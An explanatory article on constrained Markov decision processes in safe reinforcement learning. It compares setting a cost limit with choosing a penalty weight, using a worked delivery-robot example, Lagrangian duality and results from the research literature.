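# Constrained Markov decision processes: setting a safety limit or a penalty weight

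## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, collects reward, and must keep a second, separately counted quantity under a fixed limit. In AI safety work, the second quantity is usually a measure of harm or risk, such as the number of collisions. CMDPs are used mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward signal. They are part of safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train agents that earn high reward without behaving dangerously.

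A simpler method for the same purpose is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent does something dangerous. Someone then has to choose the size of the penalty, instead of the limit they would choose for a CMDP. Both methods start from the same underlying model.

### The Markov decision process

Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process (MDP) in the 1950s to describe sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five components:

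- The **states** are the situations in which the agent can find itself. For a mobile robot, a state might consist of its position, its battery level and the positions of the people nearby.
- The **actions** are the things the agent can do.
- The **transition probabilities**, P(s′|s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there.
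- The **reward**, r(s, a), is a number that scores taking action a in state s.
- The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

A **policy**, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives a probability for every available action, so a policy may involve some randomness. The **return** of a policy is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

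J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The E stands for an expectation, which is an average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's own choices. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest possible return. The designer can express preferences only through the reward. If the designer cares about pedestrians but the reward covers only speed, the best policy is the fastest one, even if it endangers pedestrians.

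### Adding a safety cost and a limit

A CMDP keeps these five components and adds two more. The first is a **safety cost**, c(s, a), a second number attached to each state and action. It can be as simple as 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it can measure the amount of damage. The expected total safety cost of a policy, J_c(π), has the same formula as the return, with c in place of r. The second addition is the **cost limit**, d, which some authors call the threshold or the budget. The problem then reads:

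maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is **feasible**. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one feasible policy exists, but this assumption can fail. For example, if every way of doing the job carries some risk, no policy meets a limit of zero. The general definition allows several safety costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough to raise the questions discussed here. The standard limit applies to an average, so individual runs may exceed it. Researchers have also studied stricter limits that hold at every step.

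The meaning of the limit d depends on how cost is totalled. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists three common ways of totalling reward, which also apply to cost: an infinite discounted sum, an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, and an average per step. For example, if a robot incurs one unit of cost every 40 steps, its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 25, its discounted total with a discount factor of 0.99 is about 2.5, and its average per step is 0.025. The robot would just meet a limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum, but the same limit would be too loose to be useful for the other two.

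In this formulation the agent maximises return, and the safety cost only determines which policies are feasible. Suppose that the limit is 5, and that policy A has a return of 20 and a cost of 4.9, while policy B has a return of 19.9 and a cost of 0. Both are feasible, so A is preferred for its higher return. A third policy with a cost of 5.1 is infeasible, even if its return is 1,000.

### The penalty formulation

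The alternative puts the safety cost into the objective:

maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

Here λ is the **penalty weight**, a fixed number that the designer chooses before training. Both totals are sums over the same steps, so subtracting λ times the total cost from the total reward is the same as changing the reward at every step from r to r − λc. The penalty formulation is therefore an ordinary MDP with a modified reward, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will run on it.

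*Value iteration*, a standard method for MDPs, finds the best action in each state from estimates of what will follow, and the Bellman equations express the same principle. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) notes that neither is sufficient for constrained problems. In a CMDP, the limit applies to the policy as a whole, so whether a risky action in one state is acceptable depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses up elsewhere.

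The penalty weight λ sets how much extra reward justifies one extra unit of cost. With λ = 2, an extra unit of cost is worth accepting if it brings more than two extra units of reward. The penalty applies to every unit of cost, including those a limit would have allowed. In the comparison above, policy B scores higher than policy A once λ exceeds about 0.02, because the penalty on A's 4.9 units of cost then outweighs its advantage of 0.1 in return.

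The designer sets the limit d in the constrained formulation and the weight λ in the penalty formulation. The limit is an amount of safety cost, and the weight is an amount of reward per unit of safety cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post introducing a set of training environments, illustrates both formulations with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer fixes the fine before training under a penalty, but fixes an acceptable collision rate under a constraint. The fine then rises during training until the car meets that rate.

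### A delivery robot with three routes

A smaller example makes the calculations easier. A robot carries parcels from a depot to a single address and chooses one of three routes for each delivery. The detour follows an empty service road, the walkway is shared with pedestrians, and the shortcut crosses a crowded square. Faster deliveries earn more reward. The safety cost is the number of times the robot passes too close to a person. All the numbers in this example are invented.

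| Route | Reward per delivery | Safety cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Walkway | 8 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 4 |

As an MDP this is about as small as they come. There is one state in which the robot has anything to decide (at the depot, with a parcel), there are three actions, and each delivery ends after one decision, so the discount factor plays no part. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. If the robot takes the detour with probability p₁, the walkway with probability p₂ and the shortcut with probability p₃, then

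J_r = 4p₁ + 8p₂ + 10p₃ and J_c = p₂ + 4p₃

On a chart with safety cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the detour sits at a cost of 0 and a reward of 4, the walkway at a cost of 1 and a reward of 8, and the shortcut at a cost of 4 and a reward of 10. A line through the three points rises steeply at first, gaining four units of reward for the first unit of cost, and then flattens, gaining only two more for the next three. Random policies lie between the points. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the detour and the walkway has a return of 6 and a cost of 0.5, halfway along the line that joins the two.

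A designer who uses a limit draws a vertical line at d and excludes every policy to the right of it. A designer who uses a penalty subtracts λ points from the reward for each close pass and chooses the policy with the highest resulting score. The table does not show how bad a close pass is, so the designer has to judge that when choosing d or λ.

### From operations research to safe reinforcement learning

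CMDPs are older than their use in AI safety. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* traces the theory back to Derman and Klein, with further work by Kallenberg on finite-state models and later books by Altman and by Piunovskiy. Much of the early demand came from communication networks. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* cites Lazar, and Hsiao and Lazar, who used CMDPs to maximise network throughput.

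Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, explains why such problems call for several separate bounds. Older networks each carried one kind of traffic, but newer ones carried voice, video and data together, each with its own requirements for delay, loss and throughput. In one type of network, a user could sign a contract that guaranteed these bounds for the length of a session. The limit could then come from a customer, outside the optimisation problem, whereas designers of safe agents do not always have a customer to set it.

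Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, which must minimise one cost while keeping others within bounds. The safety literature replaces the first cost with a reward to maximise but otherwise keeps the problem the same. For models with finitely many states, Altman showed how to turn the problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. This approach requires a known model and a manageable number of states, which a robot learning from camera images doesn't have.

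Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, extended constrained methods to large problems. In 2017 Achiam and co-workers published Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam's thesis presents as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each iteration. The method limits each update to policies close to the current one, whose return and safety cost it can estimate from data it already has. A mathematical bound limits how far the true safety cost can be from the estimate. The exact update derived from the theory takes steps too small to be useful, so the algorithm used in practice approximates it. It trained networks with thousands of parameters on simulated locomotion tasks.

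Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it is still learning. The paper argued that safety requirements should be separate from the task description, and that constraints are a natural way to write them down. It also introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 simulated benchmark environments in which a robot carries out a task among obstacles and receives reward and safety cost as separate signals.

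The CMDP has remained the standard model for safe reinforcement learning since then. Kushwaha and colleagues call it "the prevalent formalism", and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, also treats it as the usual model. It has competitors, though. *RECREG* (2026) divides the field into methods that build safety into the learning objective and methods that rely on an external mechanism, such as a shield that overrides dangerous actions.

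*RECREG* places CMDP methods in the first group because of how people solve these problems. The constraint was meant to take the safety cost out of the objective, but according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the typical method brings the cost back in with a multiplier λ, and the optimisation finds the value of λ that corresponds to the limit d. The objective therefore still contains a weight, although the designer no longer sets it by hand.

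### The designer's remaining choice

Someone has to choose the limit too, and Ray and colleagues describe it as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting fixed before training. One set of experiments in Achiam's thesis uses a limit of 25 for a simple robot that has to reach a goal, 50 for a wheeled robot on a button-pressing task, and 200 for a four-legged robot on the same kind of task.

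Opinions differ on how much CMDPs help the designer. OpenAI's post argues that designers can now "pick outcomes" and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. Ray and colleagues also report the criticism that someone still has to specify the safety cost, and mistakes in it can still produce an unsafe agent, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. The same doubt applies to the limit. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, asks on theoretical grounds whether CMDPs add much to ordinary MDPs, given reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton's hypothesis that a single reward signal can express any goal.

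To set a penalty weight, the designer of the delivery robot must decide how much reward a close pass is worth. Does setting a limit on close passes instead avoid that decision, or does the designer still make it by choosing the limit?

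## Why is a safety penalty inside the reward hard to weight?

Once the penalty is subtracted, the delivery robot's detour scores 4, its walkway 8 − λ and its shortcut 10 − 4λ. Two comparisons settle which route has the highest score:

- The shortcut beats the walkway when 10 − 4λ > 8 − λ, which simplifies to λ < 2/3.
- The walkway beats the detour when 8 − λ > 4, which simplifies to λ < 4.

| Penalty weight | Best route | Reward per delivery | Close passes per delivery |
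|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Shortcut | 10 | 4 |
| Between 2/3 and 4 | Walkway | 8 | 1 |
| Above 4 | Detour | 4 | 0 |

Choosing a route at random cannot beat the best single route, because a random policy's score is a weighted average of the three routes' scores. At λ = 2/3 and at λ = 4, two routes tie, and every mixture of those two has the same score.

### Weights that are too low or too high

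Suppose the operator would accept one close pass per delivery for the sake of speed, but not four, so the walkway is the right route. A designer who sets λ = 0.5 gets the shortcut instead, because it scores 8 and the walkway scores 7.5. Over 100 deliveries, the robot passes too close to someone 400 times instead of 100 and gains 200 extra units of reward. The optimisation is working correctly, since at that weight the three extra close passes subtract 1.5 points from the score of each delivery and the faster route adds 2.

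If the designer sets λ = 5, the robot takes the detour, which scores 4 against 3 for the walkway, and the operator loses half the reward. The loss can be greater if the service road is closed and the robot can wait at the depot for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The walkway still scores 8 − λ, so with any weight above 8 the robot stays at the depot and delivers nothing.

The outcome changes abruptly as λ rises. Raising λ from 0.7 to 3.9 has no effect, while raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 removes three quarters of the close passes. A designer who adjusts the weight and watches the number of close passes therefore gets no warning before a switch. A robot with thousands of possible policies has many more switch points, and its behaviour may change more gradually, but the designer still does not know in advance where the large changes are.

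The depot robot's problem also arises in more realistic simulations. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to drive to a goal without a map. In some of their environments, hitting an obstacle counts as a collision but does not stop the robot. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses a little at every step, so it can earn more by driving through an obstacle than by going around it. Marchesini and colleagues consider these obstacles the main challenge in designing a safe agent for their tasks.

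### What happens when the reward changes scale

Now suppose the company counts reward in a smaller unit, so every reward becomes ten times larger. The detour is worth 40, the walkway 80 and the shortcut 100. The number of close passes on each route stays the same, but the shortcut now beats the walkway when 100 − 4λ > 80 − λ, which is true for any weight below 6.67. The walkway beats the detour for any weight below 40.

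A weight of 2 used to select the walkway. After the change, it selects the shortcut, which scores 92 against the walkway's 78, and the number of close passes rises fourfold.

Each switch point is the difference in reward between two routes divided by the difference in their safety cost. Multiplying the rewards by ten therefore multiplies the switch points by ten, while doubling the safety costs halves them. If a faulty sensor recorded every close pass twice, the switch points in the original example would fall from 2/3 and 4 to 1/3 and 2. An engineer who rescales the reward, perhaps only to make training more stable, also changes how safely the agent behaves unless they rescale the weight to match.

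### Setting a weight before training

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that penalty weights are hard to set, and the delivery robot illustrates each difficulty they describe.

A penalty weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. An engineer who hears that a colleague used λ = 2 learns nothing about how safe the robot is without knowing that scale. For the same reason, there is no obvious value to start from when choosing a weight.

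The effect of a penalty weight is also often nonlinear, so it is hard to predict what an adjustment will do even within one task. Doubling the robot's penalty weight from 1 to 2 changes nothing, but doubling it from 3 to 6 eliminates close passes.

Weights also don't transfer well between tasks. When the service road closed, the weight at which the robot stopped using the walkway rose from 4 to 8, although the walkway was the same. That weight depends on the robot's alternatives, so a weight that works in one town may fail in another.

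With several costs, the designer has to set the weights jointly. Suppose the company also penalises battery use, with weight μ, and that the detour uses 3 units of charge while the other routes use 1 each. The detour now scores 4 − 3μ and the walkway scores 8 − λ − μ, so the walkway scores higher whenever λ is below 4 + 2μ. If the designer had chosen λ = 5 to keep the robot on the detour, adding a battery penalty with μ = 1 would raise this threshold from 4 to 6 and send the robot back to the walkway, even though λ had not changed.

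In practice people find a weight by training, looking at the result and training again. Ramirez and colleagues measured how long this can take on a task unrelated to safety. They trained a neural network to classify data while using no more than half of its parameters, with a penalty on the number in use. Their first two runs used weights that left 25% and 85% of the parameters in use. They then searched by bisection, repeatedly trying a weight between the two whose results were closest to the target on either side. They needed five more runs, for a total of seven complete training runs, to meet the requirement to within one percentage point without removing more parameters than necessary.

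Seven runs take little time for a small network. Ramirez and colleagues timed penalised training on a sparsity task of this kind at about eight minutes a run. The same search would take far longer for a model that needs weeks to train. In a safety task, the search can also cause harm, because half the weights tried in a bisection turn out too low, and an agent that learns in the real world with too low a weight does actual harm during training. However, the experiment had a precise numerical target, and a designer who would be satisfied with a rough balance might stop after two or three runs.

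Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning of a penalty often gives an adequate result. They also consider a penalty the more natural choice when the designer only wants to discourage something and there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable amounts.

### When any sufficiently large penalty works

A weight is much easier to choose if the designer wants no unsafe events at all and the agent can avoid them, because the designer then needs only a lower bound. In the original delivery example, every weight above 4 makes the robot take the detour, whether the weight is 5 or 5,000. The larger weight does no harm, since a robot that never passes too close to anyone never incurs the penalty.

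*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives such a bound. It assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an engineer can list the unsafe states. For a car, these might be the states in which it is touching a pedestrian. The engineer does not have to list the *irrecoverable* states, which are not yet unsafe but lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. A car is in an irrecoverable state when it is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

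The main assumption is that an agent in any irrecoverable state will reach an unsafe state fairly soon, within H* steps. In the car example, H* depends on how long the car takes to stop.

Thomas and colleagues then change the rules of the environment. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount factor. To find how large C must be, they compare the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one:

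1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps before it receives −C for ever. The discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can remain in safe states for ever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its total is r_min / (1 − γ).
3. Safe actions are always better if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H* < r_min.
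4. Solving for C gives C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if disaster follows within 10 steps, 1.73 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. C has to grow with the delay because the agent can collect high rewards before the penalty arrives, and discounting gives a later penalty less weight at the moment of decision.

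The formula requires only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and H*, so nobody has to judge how bad a collision is. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the bound by ten, but a learning program can adjust for this automatically. The one that Thomas and colleagues built estimates r_min and r_max from its own experience and recalculates C as it learns. The researchers had to choose how many steps the program looks ahead, because the true H* is unknown. They tried 5 and 10, and settled on 10.

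They tested the program on four simulated robots that walk, hop or run. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The program earned rewards comparable to those of several other safe learning methods, with fewer violations. Some violations still occurred, which the theory gives a reason to expect, because the guarantee holds only if the program's predictions always include what will happen next, which is not certain while the model is still learning from data.

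### Conditions for a sufficient penalty

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, studied the same question for a wider class of systems, including continuous-time systems. They apply a penalty, p, once, when the agent reaches failure. They divide states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever and those from which it cannot. If there is an upper bound on the time to failure from every state in the second group, then some finite penalty p* is enough. For every penalty above p*, the best policy never fails when failure is avoidable, and it collects as much reward as any safe policy could.

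In their formula, the minimum penalty p* grows exponentially with the ratio between the time to failure and the agent's time horizon, which the discounting determines. In their example, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it drives towards a goal at the far end, but gains reward while it falls off the near edge, until it hits the ground. With the settings used in their plots, the minimum penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, about 295 for five units, and about 43,900 for ten. They suggest penalising the first event that makes failure inevitable, such as leaving the shelf, instead of the crash.

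The penalty needed to keep a system safe also depends on how the designer writes the reward. Massiani and colleagues tested three rewards on the same simulated satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. The second reward was for being near the right height at any speed, so the satellite could earn it while already moving too fast to recover, and the required penalty rose to 111. The third reward, which discouraged high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136. A designer who switched from the first reward to the second without changing the penalty could therefore have ended up with an unsafe satellite.

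This result applies only to a limit of zero, so it only partly answers the objections to penalties. Massiani and colleagues show that when the designer allows some risk, there may be no penalty for which every optimal policy is both safe enough and as rewarding as possible.

They also work with deterministic systems. They expect the result to extend to systems with some randomness if the agent can still rule out failure. In many real tasks, it cannot. If a pedestrian can step in front of the delivery robot at any moment, every route carries some risk, and a penalty large enough to exclude all risk keeps the robot at the depot. The designer therefore still has to decide how much reward a close pass is worth.

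The proof applies to exact solutions. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the value of many states, so a penalty in dangerous states can also alter its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough to make such a network safe.

### What a very large penalty does to training

If any penalty above p* is enough in theory, a designer who cannot calculate p* might choose a very large one. Massiani and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning hard to solve numerically.

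A large penalty can hinder exploration, because an agent has to try actions before it knows which are good. A robot learning to walk will fall during its first attempts. If it loses 10,000 points for each fall and earns 1 for each good step, it may learn that standing still is better than anything else it has tried, and never discover how to walk. Making the penalty larger also doesn't help the agent locate the danger. Marchesini and colleagues note that when the safety cost is simply 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the agent has to visit many unsafe states to learn where they are. They instead used a graded penalty, based on how often the policy would choose the dangerous action in states close to a known collision. In their tests, agents trained with this penalty behaved unsafely much less often.

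The penalty causes poor conditioning by making the objective very steep in some directions and leaving it almost flat in others. Training must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, where changes to the policy affect the safety cost. Those steps make hardly any progress in the flat directions, where changes affect only the reward. Large penalties also make small differences in reward hard to detect. If a network's estimates are wrong by 0.1% of a penalty of 10,000, the error is 10 points, which is as much as the delivery robot earns from its fastest route.

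Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, measured how much a larger penalty weight slows training. Their agent has no task reward. It tries to spread its time as evenly as possible over the available states and actions while keeping its average safety cost within a limit. The penalty is the square of the amount by which that cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by a parameter, β. On a small grid with four holes to avoid, training took about 2,200 rounds with β = 0.005, 5,000 with β = 1 and 10,000 with β = 100.

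The same grid shows how the penalty depends on the scale of the cost signal. Wolf and colleagues first set the cost of entering a hole at 50 and tried values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. When they reduced the cost to 2, they needed larger values to get similar results, and tried 0.013 to 0.25. β had to rise even though the smaller cost also loosened the requirement, which now works out to about one step in 2,000 spent in a hole instead of one in 50,000. Because Wolf and colleagues chose both ranges themselves, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its exact size. For a penalty on the cost itself, like the delivery robot's, a cost signal 25 times smaller requires a weight exactly 25 times larger.

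Their other results are more favourable to penalties. Once β was large enough for the agent to respect the limit, increasing it by several orders of magnitude barely changed the quality of exploration and mainly slowed training. The delivery robot is much more sensitive to its weight, and raising it from 3 to 5 halves the reward. This is because the robot is penalised for every close pass, so a higher weight keeps pushing it towards having none. The agent on the grid is penalised only for cost above the limit, so once it is within the limit, a higher β gives it no reason to reduce cost further. Ramirez and colleagues exclude this second kind of penalty from their criticism because they consider it a way of solving the constrained problem. A designer who uses one doesn't need to choose the weight precisely, but has to choose a limit as well.

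## Why does a cost limit leave the designer with the same choice?

A designer who sets a limit never writes down how much reward would justify a close pass, but the limit implies a figure. Anyone who knows the reward and risk of each available route can calculate it. For the delivery robot, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the same relation between the limit and the implied figure holds in much larger problems.

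### The delivery robot under a limit

Suppose the company allows an average of 0.5 close passes per delivery. The detour meets this limit but earns only 4. The walkway earns 8 with one close pass, so the robot can take it on half of its deliveries and the detour on the other half, for an average return of 6. Using the allowance on the shortcut instead would earn less, because the shortcut gains only 1.5 units of reward per close pass over the detour, while the walkway gains 4.

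With a limit of 2 close passes per delivery, the robot could take the walkway every time and stay one below the limit. Switching a delivery to the shortcut adds 3 close passes and 2 units of reward, so the robot takes the shortcut on a third of deliveries, for an average return of 8.67.

| Cost limit d | Best policy | Return | Penalty weights that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detour | 4 | 4 or more |
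| 0.5 | Half detour, half walkway | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | Walkway | 8 | 2/3 to 4 |
| 2 | Two thirds walkway, one third shortcut | 8.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Shortcut | 10 | 0 to 2/3 |

The last column lists the penalty weights at which the same policy also has the highest score. Every limit in the table has at least one such weight. For example, the detour and the walkway tie for the highest score at λ = 4, so their equal mixture also has that score, as does every other mixture of the two. The general proof uses a description of policies that makes the whole problem linear.

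### The constrained problem as a linear program

The robot's return is a weighted average of three numbers because it makes only one decision per delivery. In longer tasks, early actions determine which states come later, so averaging two policies' action probabilities may not average their returns. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and reaches the second junction only by turning left at the first. A policy that always turns left earns 1, and one that always turns right earns 0. A policy that turns left half the time at each junction earns 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.5, the average of the other two policies' returns.

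The **occupancy measure** avoids this difficulty. It records the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that spends its first step in a corridor and every later step in a warehouse has a share of 0.1 in the corridor and 0.9 in the warehouse. The return is the average reward under these shares, divided by (1 − γ), and the safety cost follows in the same way. Both are therefore linear in ν, which gives this linear program:

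maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

- Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- for every state s, Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

The first condition is the cost limit. The second requires the time an agent spends in a state to equal the time that flows into it, from the start or from other states. In this condition, p₀(s) is the chance of starting in state s. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that any set of shares that meets both conditions belongs to some policy. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives that policy: π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σₐ ν(s, a).

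Averaging two occupancy measures gives another valid one, whose return and cost are the averages of the original two. In the junction example, the average of the two policies' occupancy measures corresponds to turning left half the time at the first junction and always at the second. That policy earns 0.5, the same as if the agent had tossed a coin once at the start to choose between the two original policies.

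### Adding the limit to the objective

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a price to the constraint. The *Lagrangian*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines return, safety cost and limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the **Lagrange multiplier**, which cannot be negative. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J_r − λJ_c, the objective in the penalty formulation with weight λ.

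The constrained problem has the same solution as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_r. If the policy exceeds the limit by any amount, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. A designer who expects this will choose the feasible policy with the highest return.

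In the reverse order, someone fixes λ first and the agent then finds the best policy for it. The resulting value, g(λ), is an upper bound on the best feasible return, because the agent can still choose the best feasible policy, whose bracket is never positive. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

For the delivery robot with d = 2, g(λ) is the score of the best route plus 2λ:

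- At λ = 0.5 the shortcut scores 8, so g = 9.
- At λ = 2/3 the walkway and the shortcut both score 7.33, so g = 8.67.
- At λ = 2 the walkway scores 6, so g = 10.
- At λ = 5 the detour scores 4, so g = 14.

The lowest bound is 8.67, at λ = 2/3, which equals the robot's best return under the limit. The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*, which is zero here. If the gap were positive, even the lowest bound would exceed the best feasible return, and setting a limit would no longer be equivalent to choosing a weight.

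### The multiplier as a slope

Let R(d) be the highest return available under the limit d. The graph of R(d) against d is the **trade-off curve**. For the delivery robot, the curve starts at a return of 4, rises by 4 per unit of d until d = 1, then rises by 2/3 per unit until d = 4, and is flat after that. These slopes equal the weights in the table, and three steps show why.

1. The curve never gets steeper as d increases. Take the best policies for two different limits and toss a coin at the start to decide which one to follow. The mixture has the average return of the two policies, and its cost is no higher than the average of the two limits. The curve halfway between the limits is therefore at least as high as the straight line joining its two points.
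2. A curve of this shape has, at each point, a straight line that touches it there and lies nowhere below it. Let λ* be the slope of the line at d. Then every policy satisfies J_r(π) ≤ R(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d).
3. Rearranging gives J_r(π) − λ*J_c(π) ≤ R(d) − λ*d. The best policy under the limit reaches the right-hand side exactly, so no policy has a higher score under a penalty with weight λ*.

A designer who chooses d therefore also chooses λ*, even if they never calculate it. At d = 0.5, the company gives up 4 units of reward for the last close pass it prevents. At d = 2, it gives up only 2/3 of a unit. If a manager thinks avoiding a close pass is worth 2 units, only d = 1 fits that judgement. At d = 0.5 the company gives up too much reward, and at d = 2 it could prevent more close passes for less reward than the manager thinks they are worth.

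Economists call such a multiplier a *shadow price*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines it as the value of one more unit of a constrained resource, and warns that it predicts the gain accurately only for small changes. For the delivery robot, the shadow price at d = 0.5 is 4, which predicts a gain of 8 from raising the limit by 2 units. The actual gain is 3 because the curve becomes less steep at d = 1.

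At the corner, tightening the limit below 1 loses the company 4 units of reward per close pass, while loosening it gains only 2/3. The walkway is optimal under any multiplier between these values. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) studies corners of this kind and finds that a multiplier there is only an upper bound on the gain from loosening the limit, and that the smallest multiplier gives the best estimate.

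The coin toss in the first step matters because it lets the agent in a CMDP fill any dip in the curve by mixing the policies on either side of it. In other control problems the curve can have dips, and *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a multiplier may then exist without measuring the value of a larger budget.

### The conditions for a zero duality gap

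For problems with finitely many states and actions, the standard theory of linear programs shows that whenever some policy meets the limit, a multiplier exists and the duality gap is zero. Robots with continuous positions and speeds need a more general argument, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) provides.

The theorem requires that the reward and the safety cost be bounded and that some policy meet every limit with room to spare, which is known as *Slater's condition*. The proof uses the mixing argument above, with occupancy measures in place of the coin. Slater's condition is needed because the curve might be infinitely steep at the smallest feasible limit, and then no finite multiplier would match it. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition at d = 0, because no route has a negative cost. A multiplier of 4 is still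 enough there, because the robot's curve has only a few straight pieces.

The result surprised some readers because the constrained problem is not convex in the policy. Non-convex problems often have a positive duality gap, so solving the dual gives only an approximate answer. Paternain and colleagues conclude that limits and weights "trace the same Pareto front" (the same trade-off curve). *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. However, it also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy.

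The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore also bound the gap for networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

(B_r + λB_c) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and safety cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. The bound contains the multiplier, so it is weakest where the limit is tight and the curve is steep. They describe this as paying "almost no price" for using a network.

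A reviewer disagreed, in the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, objecting that discount factors are usually close to 1, so dividing by (1 − γ) can make the error large. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies ε by 100. The reviewer also doubted that networks can closely approximate every policy in practice, even when they could in theory, and considered it a strong assumption that a feasible policy exists, since designers can set the limits as they please. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that the zero-gap result was not trivial but still found the claim about networks too good to be true.

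Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid where an agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The bridge on the shorter path is unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap almost vanished. With an approximate learning step, it shrank more slowly. When they made the policy coarser by treating neighbouring squares as one state, the gap grew, and with the coarsest version the agent could not learn the task. The correspondence is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how well training works.

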